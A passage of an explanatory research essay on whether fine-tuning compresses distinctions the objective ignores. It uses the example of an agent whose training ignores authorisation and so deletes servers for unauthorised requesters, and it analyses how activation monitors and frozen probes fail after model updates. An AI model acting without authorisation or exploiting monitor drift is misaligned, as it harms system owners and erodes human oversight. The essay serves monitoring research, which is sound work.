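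What people retain also depends on whether the rule they are learning needs more than one dimension. Ell, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and generalization of within-category representations in a rule-based category structure*, used circles with a line attached, where the size of the circle and the angle of the line were correlated within each category. In their earlier work, people who classified such figures by one dimension alone did not learn the correlation, while people trained by inference did. In the new experiment the rule needed both dimensions, for example "large and steep, or small and shallow", and both groups learned the correlation. When they drew the missing part of a figure, it correlated with the part they had been given at 0.19 after classification and 0.32 after inference. People can therefore learn more than the label from classification, provided the label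 depends on enough of what they see.

### What children notice

Young children ignore less than adults do, so comparing the two can show what adults miss. Daniel Plebanek and Vladimir Sloutsky, in *Costs of Selective Attention* (2017), showed 35 adults and 34 children aged four and five a red shape overlapping a green one, and told them to watch one colour. The shapes disappeared briefly, and sometimes one had changed when they came back. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Children Notice Information That Adults Miss*, adults noticed 94% of changes to the shape they were watching and children 86%. But children noticed more of the changes to the other shape, 77% compared with 63% for adults.

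In a second task, the same people searched drawings of creatures for one feature, such as an X on the body. Children and adults remembered that feature equally well afterwards. For features nobody had mentioned, such as the tail, children's memory was 72% accurate and adults' was 59%.

These adults were following an instruction given minutes earlier, so their misses show the effect of selective attention but not of a long history of ignoring something. The misses also seem easy to avoid. In Medical Xpress' *Warning to adults* (2019), Sloutsky says that adults have no problem spreading their attention when they need to.

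Adults often fail a surprise question about something they have just attended to but no longer need. Psychologists call this attribute amnesia. Adults do much better once they expect the question, so they can evidently take the information in but don't keep it. Children remember such information better than adults do, according to *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* (2024).

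### A lifetime of ignoring a sound

Laboratory training lasts hours, but people ignore some differences between speech sounds for decades. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that at six to eight months, infants from English-speaking homes could tell apart certain Hindi consonants that English does not distinguish. By ten to twelve months most could not. Developmental psychologists call this change perceptual narrowing.

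Narrowing involves gains as well as losses. In a 2006 study, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested whether American and Japanese infants could tell "r" from "l", on a task where guessing would score 50%. Both groups scored about 64% at six to eight months. By ten to twelve months, the Americans had risen to about 74% and the Japanese had fallen to about 60%. Most of the gap came from improvement in the American infants, who needed the distinction.

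Adult Japanese speakers often can't reliably hear the difference between "r" and "l", but they keep some sensitivity to the sound that carries it. The main cue is the voice's third resonance, which starts lower for "r" than for "l". In 1975 Kuniko Miyawaki and colleagues played that resonance by itself, so that it no longer sounded like speech. Japanese listeners told the versions apart about as well as Americans did, but they did much worse when the resonance was part of a syllable. The difference was still present in the early stages of their hearing, but their speech processing made little use of it.

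Practice brings part of the ability back. Ann Bradlow and colleagues reported in 1997 that Japanese adults improved from 65% to 81% at identifying "r" and "l" after 45 training sessions, which used many words recorded by several speakers. Three months later, they had kept most of the gain. This is a substantial recovery after decades of disuse, but it closed less than half of the gap to a perfect score.

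### What to expect of a model

If models resemble people here, an agent long rewarded regardless of authorisation should be slower to start using authorisation than one never trained that way. The training task should also matter. An agent that has to predict who sent a request, as well as complete it, is closer to Hoffman and Rehder's inference group, so it should lose less of its use of authorisation. Retraining should restore some of the lost use, though perhaps not all.

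ALCOVE is a poor guide to how complete the restoration would be, because full recovery is built into the model. Learning in ALCOVE changes the attention weights but can't change the coordinates. Fine-tuning can alter the computations that produce a hidden state, so it could in principle remove a distinction that ALCOVE can only give less weight. The Japanese listeners' intact hearing for isolated resonances is also a poor guide, because it depends on a sensory system that language learning leaves mostly alone.

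Some of the difficulty people have also has no direct counterpart in a language model. People who stopped looking at the button never received the information on it, whereas a model processes every token of a request, including the ones it has learned to disregard. In that respect, a model should learn to use a cue it had ignored more easily than a person would.

Adults get much better at remembering outdated information as soon as they know they might need it. But the models that Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned towards one of two cultural outlooks remained hard to steer to the other, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. An overseer therefore can't assume that telling a model to consider a distinction will undo training that taught the model to ignore it.

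## Why would training compress what the objective ignores, and when would it not?

Fine-tuning could weaken a distinction in a model's hidden states in several ways, which differ greatly in speed and in what they leave behind.

### A weight that nothing rewards

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model's outputs score. A weight's gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Suppose some of an agent's weights compute whether a request is authorised, and the result doesn't affect the reward. The gradient on those weights is then zero on average, so training doesn't push the distinction out or repair it if it gets damaged. Similar damage to the weights that compute how difficult a task is would make the agent finish fewer tasks, and the gradient would undo it.

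Some damage is hard to avoid because each step uses only a small sample of the data, which makes its gradient noisy. Luo and colleagues traced the slow loss in their grammar experiments to this noise. The fast change in behaviour had a different source. In a simplified version of the problem, they showed that the first push on the outputs equals the difference between the next-token probabilities in the fine-tuning data and in the pretraining data. Once the model has adopted the new probabilities, that push is gone and only noise remains.

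Random gradients move weights much more slowly than consistent ones. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales gradients so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step. If every step points the same way, a weight covers a distance D in D/η steps. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance after n steps is η√n, so covering D takes (D/η)² steps. Luo and colleagues found that halving the learning rate doubled the time it took to suppress a behaviour, which fits consistent gradients, and quadrupled the time it took to lose the representation behind it, which fits random ones. They also found a similar gap between the two in a model they trained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one of the languages.

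### How little weight decay does in a short run

Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the decoupled form, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay rate. With a decay rate of 0.01, a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵ and 200 steps, an unused weight keeps this share of its size:

(1 − 0.00002 × 0.01)²⁰⁰ = 0.99996

That is 99.996%. Halving the weight would take about 3.5 million steps. The table compares decay with the other kinds of movement for a weight of 0.02, assuming a constant learning rate and full-sized Adam steps.

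| Cause | Change after 200 steps | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled decay | 0.0000008 | 0.004% |
| Steps in random directions | 0.00028 | 1.4% |
| Steps that all point the same way | 0.004 | 20% |

If a distinction weakens markedly in a run this short, the likely cause is a gradient that consistently reduces it, because decoupled weight decay is not the cause and noise is unlikely to be.

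Decoupled decay differs from an older form, which adds the shrinkage to the gradient before Adam rescales it. Under the older form, a weight with no other gradient shrinks by about η per step however low the decay rate is, and 200 steps could take 20% off it.

Weight decay can also shrink unused weights a lot over a long run. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained image classifiers from scratch for about 630,000 steps. An unused weight would keep roughly 85% of its size under the settings for their simplest network, but practically none under those for their vision transformer, whose decay rate was 300 times higher. Compression in a network trained from scratch may therefore come partly from decay that a short fine-tuning run hardly applies. When fine-tuning uses a low-rank adapter, decay shrinks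 the adapter but not the original weights, so it instead pulls the model back towards its starting point.

### Interference and shared units

Training can produce a consistent gradient against a feature that interferes with the task. Suppose one unit in a network has the value r + b·i, where r is the difficulty of a request and i is its authorisation. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If the network outputs this unit's value and the right answer is r, the mean squared error is b². Its derivative with respect to b is 2b, so training pushes b towards zero and removes authorisation from the unit.

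If the network has a spare unit, training can use it to cancel the unwanted part of the shared unit. Suppose the second unit has the value c·i and the output includes v times that value. The error is then (b + vc)², which is zero when vc = −b. Gradient descent in very small steps from b = 1, c = 1 and v = 0 ends near b = 0.53, c = 1.11 and v = −0.48. Training has roughly halved the weight of authorisation in the shared unit but slightly increased it in the second. A probe can still read authorisation perfectly from the second unit, although a monitor fitted only to the shared unit would show a loss of information about authorisation.

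Whether interference erases a feature therefore depends partly on how many rewarded features compete for the same units. The network in this example can only reduce its error by dropping authorisation if it has no spare unit, but with spare units it can keep authorisation and prevent it from affecting the output.

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of networks keeping features apart in this way. The study fitted image-processing networks to the choices and reaction times of 75 people playing a game in which they had to report which way a central bird was pointing and ignore the birds around it. The networks selected the right bird by making the representations of relevant and irrelevant information orthogonal, meaning that a change in one barely affects a reading of the other. The separation was incomplete, and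 the networks, like the players, were slower and less accurate when the surrounding birds pointed a different way.

A network can also strengthen or weaken its response to a feature without rebuilding it, much as ALCOVE does with its attention weights. *A neural network model of how category learning alters perceptual similarity* (Rosedahl, Serre and Watanabe, 2024) suggests that category learning changes human perception this way. Ten people learned a rule about individual features, and ten learned categories that required combining features. Learning the rule changed performance on a same-different test more than learning the other categories did. A network that learned to adjust its response to each feature behaved like both groups. This makes adjustable attention a plausible mechanism, though the experiment was small.

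### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen ran an early controlled test of whether training suppresses features that are irrelevant to the task. Their pictures combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, from scratch to classify the pictures by one of these features, then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to read all three features from the upper layers. They also fitted classifiers to untrained networks, so they could tell whether training had weakened a feature or only strengthened another.

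Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless the classifiers could already decode it perfectly. The other two features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although accuracy stayed above the 14.3% expected from guessing. Even an untrained network preserves a lot of information about its input. In a separate test with pictures of large letters made of small letters, classifiers using one layer of an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

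Training can make even a useful feature harder to decode. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour remained almost perfectly decodable, but shape became harder to decode than before training in two layers of AlexNet. Training favoured whichever feature was easier to decode at the start. Similarly, if authorised requests in an agent's training data nearly always came from the same email domain, the agent might learn to rely on the domain and neglect the permissions.

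Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a hard one. A single layer could compute the easy feature, while the hard one depended on whether two inputs differed. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. Classifiers could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better than linear ones. But they could read a single input with about 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to did not predict the label.

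Authorisation often depends on a comparison of this kind, such as whether the person asking owns the server. After fine-tuning, a model could still represent both names without representing whether they match. But the networks in this experiment began with random weights and had not computed the comparison before training. They failed to learn a hard feature, which is weaker evidence that fine-tuning removes existing features than if they had learned the feature and then lost it.

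The experiments also do not establish what causes the suppression. Hermann and Lampinen trained the image networks with weight decay and did not measure its effect separately from that of interference.

Later work found that how strongly a network represents a feature can depend on the network's training history. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features. Features that were simpler, more common in the data or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the hidden states, even when all the features played much the same role in producing the outputs. The follow-up *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A distinction that accounts for little of the variation in a hidden state may therefore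 affect the model's behavior as much as one that accounts for more. Distinctions that a language model learned in pretraining may also be represented more strongly than those it learns later.

### When each class becomes a point

Training a classifier well past the point where it makes no mistakes on its training data can produce a more extreme change. Papyan and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last-layer hidden states of each class draw together around their average, while the class averages become equally far apart. This is called neural collapse. Researchers measure the drawing together with a ratio of within-class to between-class variance:

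NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of examples around their own class average, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages. The symbol † marks a pseudoinverse, which works like division for matrices, and Tr sums the diagonal entries. For two equally common classes measured along one line, the ratio is 2/d′². In the toy agent, where d′ for difficulty rose from 2 to 4, the ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.125.

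If an agent is trained to sort requests into hard and easy, any difference between authorised and unauthorised requests is part of the variation within each class. Complete collapse of that variation would remove the difference. Partial collapse makes the difference harder for a probe to detect only if the gap between the authorised and unauthorised averages shrinks faster than the scatter around them, or becomes so small that other noise obscures it. Suppose all the variation within a class shrinks by a factor of 100. The gap between the averages falls from 2 to 0.02, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01, so d′, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is still 2.

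In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether a network keeps distinctions that its training labels ignore. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 image network on only the five merged labels. Partway through training, its hidden states formed ten clusters matching the original classes. After the network reached perfect accuracy on its training data, these drew together into five, as neural collapse predicts.

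Each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the result. It recovered the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on new pictures, about as well as a network normally does when trained on all ten. The difference between aeroplanes and dogs was therefore still almost fully readable after heavy training on a label that ignored it.

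This is hard to reconcile with the strongest accounts of collapse. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that supervised training of this kind causes a severe loss of information useful for other tasks, such as marking out the objects in an image. According to *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025), collapse is provably optimal for standard supervised objectives. But Yang and colleagues point out that many such proofs treat each hidden state as a free variable and ignore the input. In a real network, inputs that look very different may stay apart because merging them completely is difficult and does almost nothing to improve the objective.

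The experiment is strong evidence that collapse can spare obvious distinctions, such as the one between aeroplanes and dogs, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, such as when two requests differ in only one header field.

Language models also rarely meet the conditions for full collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists several, including that the number of classes exceeds the number of dimensions by at most one and that training continues past zero error. For a model that predicts the next token, each token in the vocabulary is a class, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions. Error can't reach zero either, because the same text can continue in several ways. A long training run that rewards only the answer "buggy" or "correct" comes closer to the conditions, because it has two classes and the model may eventually stop making mistakes on its training examples.

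### Sensitivity where categories meet

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain why a network trained to classify should be most sensitive near a category boundary. They compare two quantities at each point x in the space of inputs. Categorical sensitivity is how fast the probability of each category changes with a small move from x. Neural sensitivity is how much the network's activity changes with the same move, relative to noise in that activity. Technically, both are Fisher information. Noise costs the network information about the category, and in a wide network the cost is approximately

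cost = ½ × average of (categorical sensitivity / neural sensitivity)

Neural sensitivity is most useful near the boundary between categories. If two categories follow bell curves of equal width, categorical sensitivity is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of one category. This product is 0.25 at the boundary, where P is 0.5, and about 0.01 where P is 0.99, which is 25 times smaller. If neural sensitivity follows the same pattern, a small step is five times easier to detect at the boundary than where P is 0.99, because d′ is proportional to the square root of neural sensitivity. If the widths differ, the peak in sensitivity moves slightly into the wider category.

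The probability of a category doesn't change along an irrelevant dimension, so sensitivity there doesn't reduce the loss. This fits a simulation in which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on three overlapping clusters of points. The network's sensitivity along a boundary kept falling relative to its sensitivity across the boundary. As in many of the human studies, this comparison alone can't show whether the network lost sensitivity along the boundary or only gained more across it.

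The theory gives a reason for training to favour relevant differences, but it gives a reason to discard irrelevant ones only when the network's total sensitivity is limited. If the network can become more sensitive to difficulty without becoming less sensitive to authorisation, keeping its sensitivity to authorisation does not raise the loss. Different limits on sensitivity lead to different patterns of compression. The loss in the theory also comes entirely from noise, and a language model in use has little noise in its hidden states.

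If compression occurs, it should be easier to find in later layers. *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tested networks ranging from toy examples to deep classifiers of natural images and found that categorical effects grew stronger with depth. A monitor on a middle layer might therefore keep working longer than one on the last layer.

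### Do deep networks compress at all?

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed a more general version of the worry, in which deep networks compress away task-irrelevant information as they learn. Their idea builds on the information bottleneck, a principle under which a good representation minimises

I(input; representation) − β × I(category; representation)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. β sets how much the category matters. A network that followed this principle would drop every detail that did not help predict the category.

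Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed that compression is a general feature of learning. As Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal recount, whether it occurs may depend on the function each unit applies to its input. A sigmoid unit's output levels off for large positive and large negative inputs, so many different inputs produce nearly the same value. The output of a ReLU unit, common in modern image networks, keeps rising as its input grows, and networks built from ReLU units need not show the same compression.

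The dispute is harder to settle because compression is difficult to measure. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* warns that computing mutual information for a learned representation can be very challenging, if not impossible. In a network without noise, shrinking a difference from 2 to 0.02 loses no information in principle, because multiplying by 100 restores it. With rounding or noise, much of that information may be lost. Two researchers who make different assumptions about noise can therefore disagree about whether the same network has compressed anything.

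An overseer mainly needs to know whether a monitor or a later layer can read the distinction. Hermann and Lampinen found partial suppression, which is better evidence on this question than estimates of mutual information. Their finding supports the claim that some information is lost, but not that compression is complete.

### Eight classes against a thousand

If networks discarded whatever their labels ignored, those trained on very broad classes should have poorer representations than those trained on narrow ones. Mehta and Bonner tested this by training networks on 2 to 64 classes and comparing them with networks trained on the usual 1,000. To make the broad classes, they took an existing network's representations of about 1.26 million pictures, found the directions along which the representations varied most, and split the pictures at the median along each direction. Three splits give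 eight classes, averaging more than 150,000 pictures each.

They compared each network's hidden states with human similarity judgements from 4.7 million trials in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. Networks trained on eight broad classes matched these judgements better than networks trained on 1,000 classes, and better than every large pretrained vision model in the comparison. The advantage over the 1,000-class network held for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object. It held even when the networks trained on broad classes saw only 1% of the pictures.

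Reducing the 1,000-class network to its own main dimensions did not close the gap, which suggests that training on broad classes does more than strip away detail. The choice of classes mattered too. Networks trained on eight classes based on whether things were natural, large or usually found indoors also beat the 1,000-class network on similarity judgements. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixel values matched brain responses worse than an untrained network did.

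Mehta and Bonner's result is good evidence against judging a representation by the number of labels used to train it, since a coarse objective need not produce a poor representation. But it does not show that a particular distinction the objective ignores will survive. Their test rewards agreement about which things are broadly alike, and a network could score well on it while confusing similar breeds of dog. They did not test how well fine distinctions within the eight classes survived, and they acknowledge that recognising finer categories requires further learning.

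Compression can also help with later tasks. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple learner that keeps only the directions along which unlabelled data vary most, then learns a new task from a separate set of labelled examples. Keeping as few directions as possible worked best when there was plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, but keeping more worked better when there was little unlabelled data. But the learner can't properly recover any part of the new task that depends on a direction it discarded. An overseer training a probe for authorisation could face this problem if earlier training had discarded the direction the probe needs.

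### Why a pretrained language model may behave differently

Fine-tuning starts with features that pretraining has already built, whereas Hermann and Lampinen's networks had to build theirs during training and learned the easy ones first. A pretrained model can often do well on a new task by changing how later layers use existing features, without rebuilding them. This predicts that later layers will usually stop using a distinction before it is erased, and that distinctions with many uses will last longer. If a model needs to know who sent a request in order to write a suitable reply, it still gets a gradient that protects the sender's identity, even if the reward ignores authorisation. A permission field that affects only whether the agent should act may have no comparable protection.

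Many fine-tuning runs are also short. In the earlier example, random movement changed a weight of 0.02 by about 1.4% over 200 steps. At the same learning rate, 20,000 steps would change it by about 14%. A much longer run of reinforcement learning could therefore damage a distinction that an evaluation found intact after a short run. Any large loss of a distinction within the first few hundred steps would point to interference.

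Some methods penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and the effect depends on what the penalty measures. The usual penalty in RLHF compares the model's output probabilities with those of the original model on the training prompts. If the original agent refuses unauthorised deletions, the penalty discourages the fine-tuned agent from carrying them out, which helps to keep the distinction in use. But the penalty doesn't prevent changes to hidden states that leave the output the same. A penalty on changes to the weights protects hidden states more directly. When Luo and colleagues added such a penalty, it delayed or prevented the slow loss of representations.

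## How can the change be measured, and what can each measure miss?

A fine-tuned agent that deletes servers for anyone who asks may have lost the distinction between authorised and unauthorised requests, may represent it along a new direction, or may still represent it but no longer act on it. Two probes and a behavioural test can tell these cases apart when the cases are clear-cut. Other measures compare whole sets of hidden states or weights. These need no labels, but they provide less information about any one distinction.

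### Old probes and new ones

A frozen probe is one that a researcher fits before fine-tuning and applies unchanged afterwards, including its offset and any rescaling of its inputs. For a refit probe, the researcher trains a new classifier on the fine-tuned model's hidden states. Retention is the share of the original separation that the frozen probe keeps:

retention = frozen probe's d′ after fine-tuning / its d′ before

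Dividing the refit probe's d′ by the same starting value, as Cao and colleagues do in their study of 138 fine-tuned models, gives a figure comparable to the frozen probe's. In the toy case where the authorisation difference turned by about 75 degrees, the frozen probe's figure is 0.25 and the refit probe's is 1, so the distinction has moved.

Retention is a ratio, so it doesn't show the starting level. A probe whose d′ falls from 2 to 1 and one whose d′ falls from 8 to 4 both have a retention of 0.5. The first probe's chance of ranking a random pair correctly drops from 92% to 76%, while the second still ranks almost every pair correctly.

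### What a ranking score hides

Researchers often report the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. This is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the difference between two randomly drawn scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in units of the scatter within a class. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

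AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At a d′ of 8 the AUROC is 0.99999999, and at 4 it is still 0.998.

A monitor in use ranks requests by score and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful requests score 8, and the overseer sets the threshold at 4. The monitor misses about 3 harmful requests in 100,000. Fine-tuning then lowers the harmful average to 4, the same as the threshold, without changing the harmless average. The monitor now misses half of all harmful requests, although the AUROC has barely changed. Lowering the threshold to 2 would reduce the misses to 2.3% of harmful requests but would cause false alarms on 2.3% of harmless ones.

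A threshold can also fail while d′ stays the same. If every score rises by the same amount, the gap between the classes doesn't change, but more harmless requests cross the threshold. If a threshold originally flagged 1% of harmless requests, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations would make it flag 15%.

Something similar happens with real models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. Across 16 updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset, the false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any case. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts that the probe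 flagged from 74% to 37%.

Shire and Kim also tested which checks would have detected a change in the false alarm rate. Across many layers of the first group of updates, a rule based on falls in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. A check that used the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of them and cleared 89.8% of the rest. An overseer who wants to know whether an alarm still works should therefore check its scores on harmless prompts rather than rely on AUROC. The false alarm rate can change without any distinction being erased, moved or unread, because a probe can keep its full d′ while its scores drift past a fixed threshold.

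### When a new probe succeeds where the old one failed

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private information, and tested them after routine changes to two models. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in about 2%. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the updates had mostly moved the information the old probes relied on rather than erased it.

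The choice of token also affects this result. Duan read the last token of the prompt in its chat format, just before the answer begins. Cao and colleagues show that a frozen probe can weaken there while one on the last token of the request itself keeps working. A finding that a distinction has "moved" or been "erased" therefore applies only to the layer and token tested. To extend it to the whole model, a researcher has to test the other places where the distinction could be.

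A refit probe can score well even when the model does not represent the property being tested. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a linear classifier can usually separate a few hundred examples even if their labels are random. Only the probe's score on new inputs is informative, and even that can mislead if the probe has memorised which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label. If the probe learns the control task as well as the real one, its success is poor evidence that the model represents the property.

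A frozen probe needs a control too, because fine-tuning may disturb every property the model represents at a given token. Cao and colleagues froze a second probe, which detected whether a request was long, to measure how much separation an unrelated property would lose. For authorisation, the control could be a probe for a header field the agent never needed, such as the time zone.

### Comparing distances

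Two models can encode the same items in completely different directions and still place the same items close together. To check whether they do, a researcher records each model's hidden state for every item and enters the distance between each pair of items in a table called a dissimilarity matrix, one per model. The researcher then ranks the distances within each matrix and correlates the two sets of ranks. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs, ordered by distance, are in the same order in both models.

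Because this measure uses only distances, it is unaffected by rotation and stays at 1 when a distinction moves to an unused direction. It's also a weak test for erasure. Suppose each of the toy agent's four kinds of request (easy or hard, authorised or not) is represented by its average. The difficulty and authorisation gaps are both 2 before fine-tuning, and 4 and 0.5 afterwards. The rank correlation between the distance matrices from before and after is 0.87. It would also be 0.87 if the authorisation gap had shrunk to 0.0005, because the order of the distances would be the same.

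With more items, one lost distinction affects the correlation even less. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared how models represent 21 emotions, or 210 pairs. In five model families, the matrices of the base model and the version tuned to follow instructions correlated at 0.92 or more. This is good evidence that tuning preserved the general layout. But if one pair of emotions went from being the furthest apart to the closest together, and the other 209 pairs kept their order, the correlation would still be 0.97.

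Jeong reports two further limits. The correlation can't detect uniform shrinking, because rescaling all the distances in a matrix doesn't change it. The comparison also becomes unreliable when nearly all of a model's hidden states point the same way. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, an extreme case, correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model, whatever its family. The measure also reveals little about behaviour. Small Qwen and Llama models at opposite extremes on two tests of compliance had emotion matrices that correlated at 0.81.

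Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares hidden states on the same prompts without ranking the distances. Let X and Y be tables of hidden states before and after fine-tuning, with one row per prompt and the average of each column subtracted. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation. If a model has 100 independent features that vary equally and fine-tuning erases exactly one, CKA falls from 1 to 0.995. When features vary by different amounts, the largest dominate the score, so a faint but important one counts for even less.

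CKA and dissimilarity matrices can show whether fine-tuning changed a model broadly. A researcher who cares about authorisation can make either measure more sensitive to it by choosing prompts that differ in little else. But those prompts are then labelled by authorisation, so the researcher can test for the distinction more directly with a probe.

### Numbers on either side of ten

Some distinctions come in degrees, and a researcher can then ask where along the scale a model is most sensitive. Fisher information, the neural sensitivity of the previous section, measures this. If the average hidden state at a point x on the scale is μ(x), and the scatter around it has standard deviation σ in every direction, then

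Fisher information at x = (speed at which μ changes with x)² / σ²

If fine-tuning stretched the scale at a category boundary, the curve would peak there, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory predicts. If it flattened the scale, the whole curve would drop. Rotating the scale would leave the curve unchanged, so this measure can't show whether the scale has moved. A language model's hidden states have little noise, so the researcher also has to decide what to count as scatter, such as the variation between sentences that mention the same number.

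Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, brought the methods of the speech and colour experiments to language models. The study used six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters and put numbers from 4 to 20 into ordinary sentences, such as a report that approximately so many cases were observed. It averaged the hidden states for each number over four sentences, measured the distances between numbers and compared two descriptions of them:

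smooth: distance = |log x − log y|

boundary: distance = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y have different numbers of digits

Under the smooth description, 8 and 9 are 0.12 apart and 9 and 10 are 0.11 apart. The boundary description keeps the first distance the same and raises the second to 1.11. The boundary description matched the order of the models' own distances better than the smooth one in all 106 layers of the main analysis. The average gain in rank correlation was small, between 0.02 and 0.09 depending on the model. For numbers from 70 to 130, which cross from two digits to three, the gain was between 0.16 and 0.48.

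Cacioli also measured the distance between the hidden states for neighbouring numbers, which was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large between 9 and 10 as elsewhere on the scale. This distance is only a stand-in for Fisher information, because it leaves out the scatter, but it peaks where predicted.

The controls suggest that tuning didn't cause the warping in these results, though it resembles the categorical perception that training produced in people. The base version of Llama-3-8B showed about as much warping as the instruction-tuned version, with gains of 0.032 and 0.023 respectively. Someone who had tested only the tuned models might have credited tuning with the effect. A false boundary at 15 gave no gain in any model, so the effect isn't a general unevenness in how models represent numbers. Temperatures from −20 to 100 °C also gave no gain at the line between cold and hot, where the words change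 but the format of the numbers doesn't.

The most likely cause is the format of the input. The number 10 has one more character than 9, and in most of these models it also takes one more token. Llama encodes each number as a single token and still showed the effect, so the number of tokens can't be the whole explanation. The evidence against learned categories is weaker, because Cacioli tested only one category without a matching change in format, and people disagree about where "hot" begins.

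A peak at a category boundary is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning caused it. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a researcher has to compare the same boundary before and after training, and do the same for a control boundary. Suppose an agent's requests carry a field that reads "approved: yes" or "approved: no". The control could be a field that reads "archived: yes" or "archived: no" and never affects the reward. If the gap between yes and no shrinks equally in both fields, the cause is probably general, but if it shrinks more in the approval field, fine-tuning has had an effect specific to authorisation.

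Control inputs also matter because fine-tuning can shift a model's hidden states even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes, and found a consistent shift even on random web text. Adding this shift to a fine-tuned model's hidden states while it answered unrelated questions made it produce text resembling its training data. Hidden states can therefore move far without losing a distinction. A constant shift doesn't affect d′ or CKA, but it can push a monitor's scores across a fixed threshold. The shift may be weaker in broader training, since mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of it.

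### Counting dimensions

The most general worry about compression is that fine-tuning squeezes everything a model represents into fewer dimensions. Effective rank puts a number on this. The researcher finds the independent directions along which hidden states vary and calculates the share of the total variance, pᵢ, that lies along each one. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2. If one direction has 90% of the variance and the other has 10%, the effective rank is 1.38.

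*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracks effective rank through the training of a chat model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during direct preference optimisation, then fell during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check. This last stage also made the model's answers less varied. The model then solved more problems from a mathematics contest than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. An overseer might take this as a reason to look harder for lost distinctions after reinforcement learning than after the other two stages. But the result comes from one sequence of stages, so their order could also matter.

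A fall in effective rank doesn't show that any particular distinction shrank. In the toy agent, effective rank starts at 2 because the two numbers have equal variance. It falls to 1.59 when fine-tuning widens the difficulty gap to 4 and narrows the authorisation gap to 0.5. But it would fall to the same value if the difficulty gap grew to 5.8 and the authorisation gap stayed at 2. An overseer would lose most of the authorisation signal in the first case and none of it in the second.

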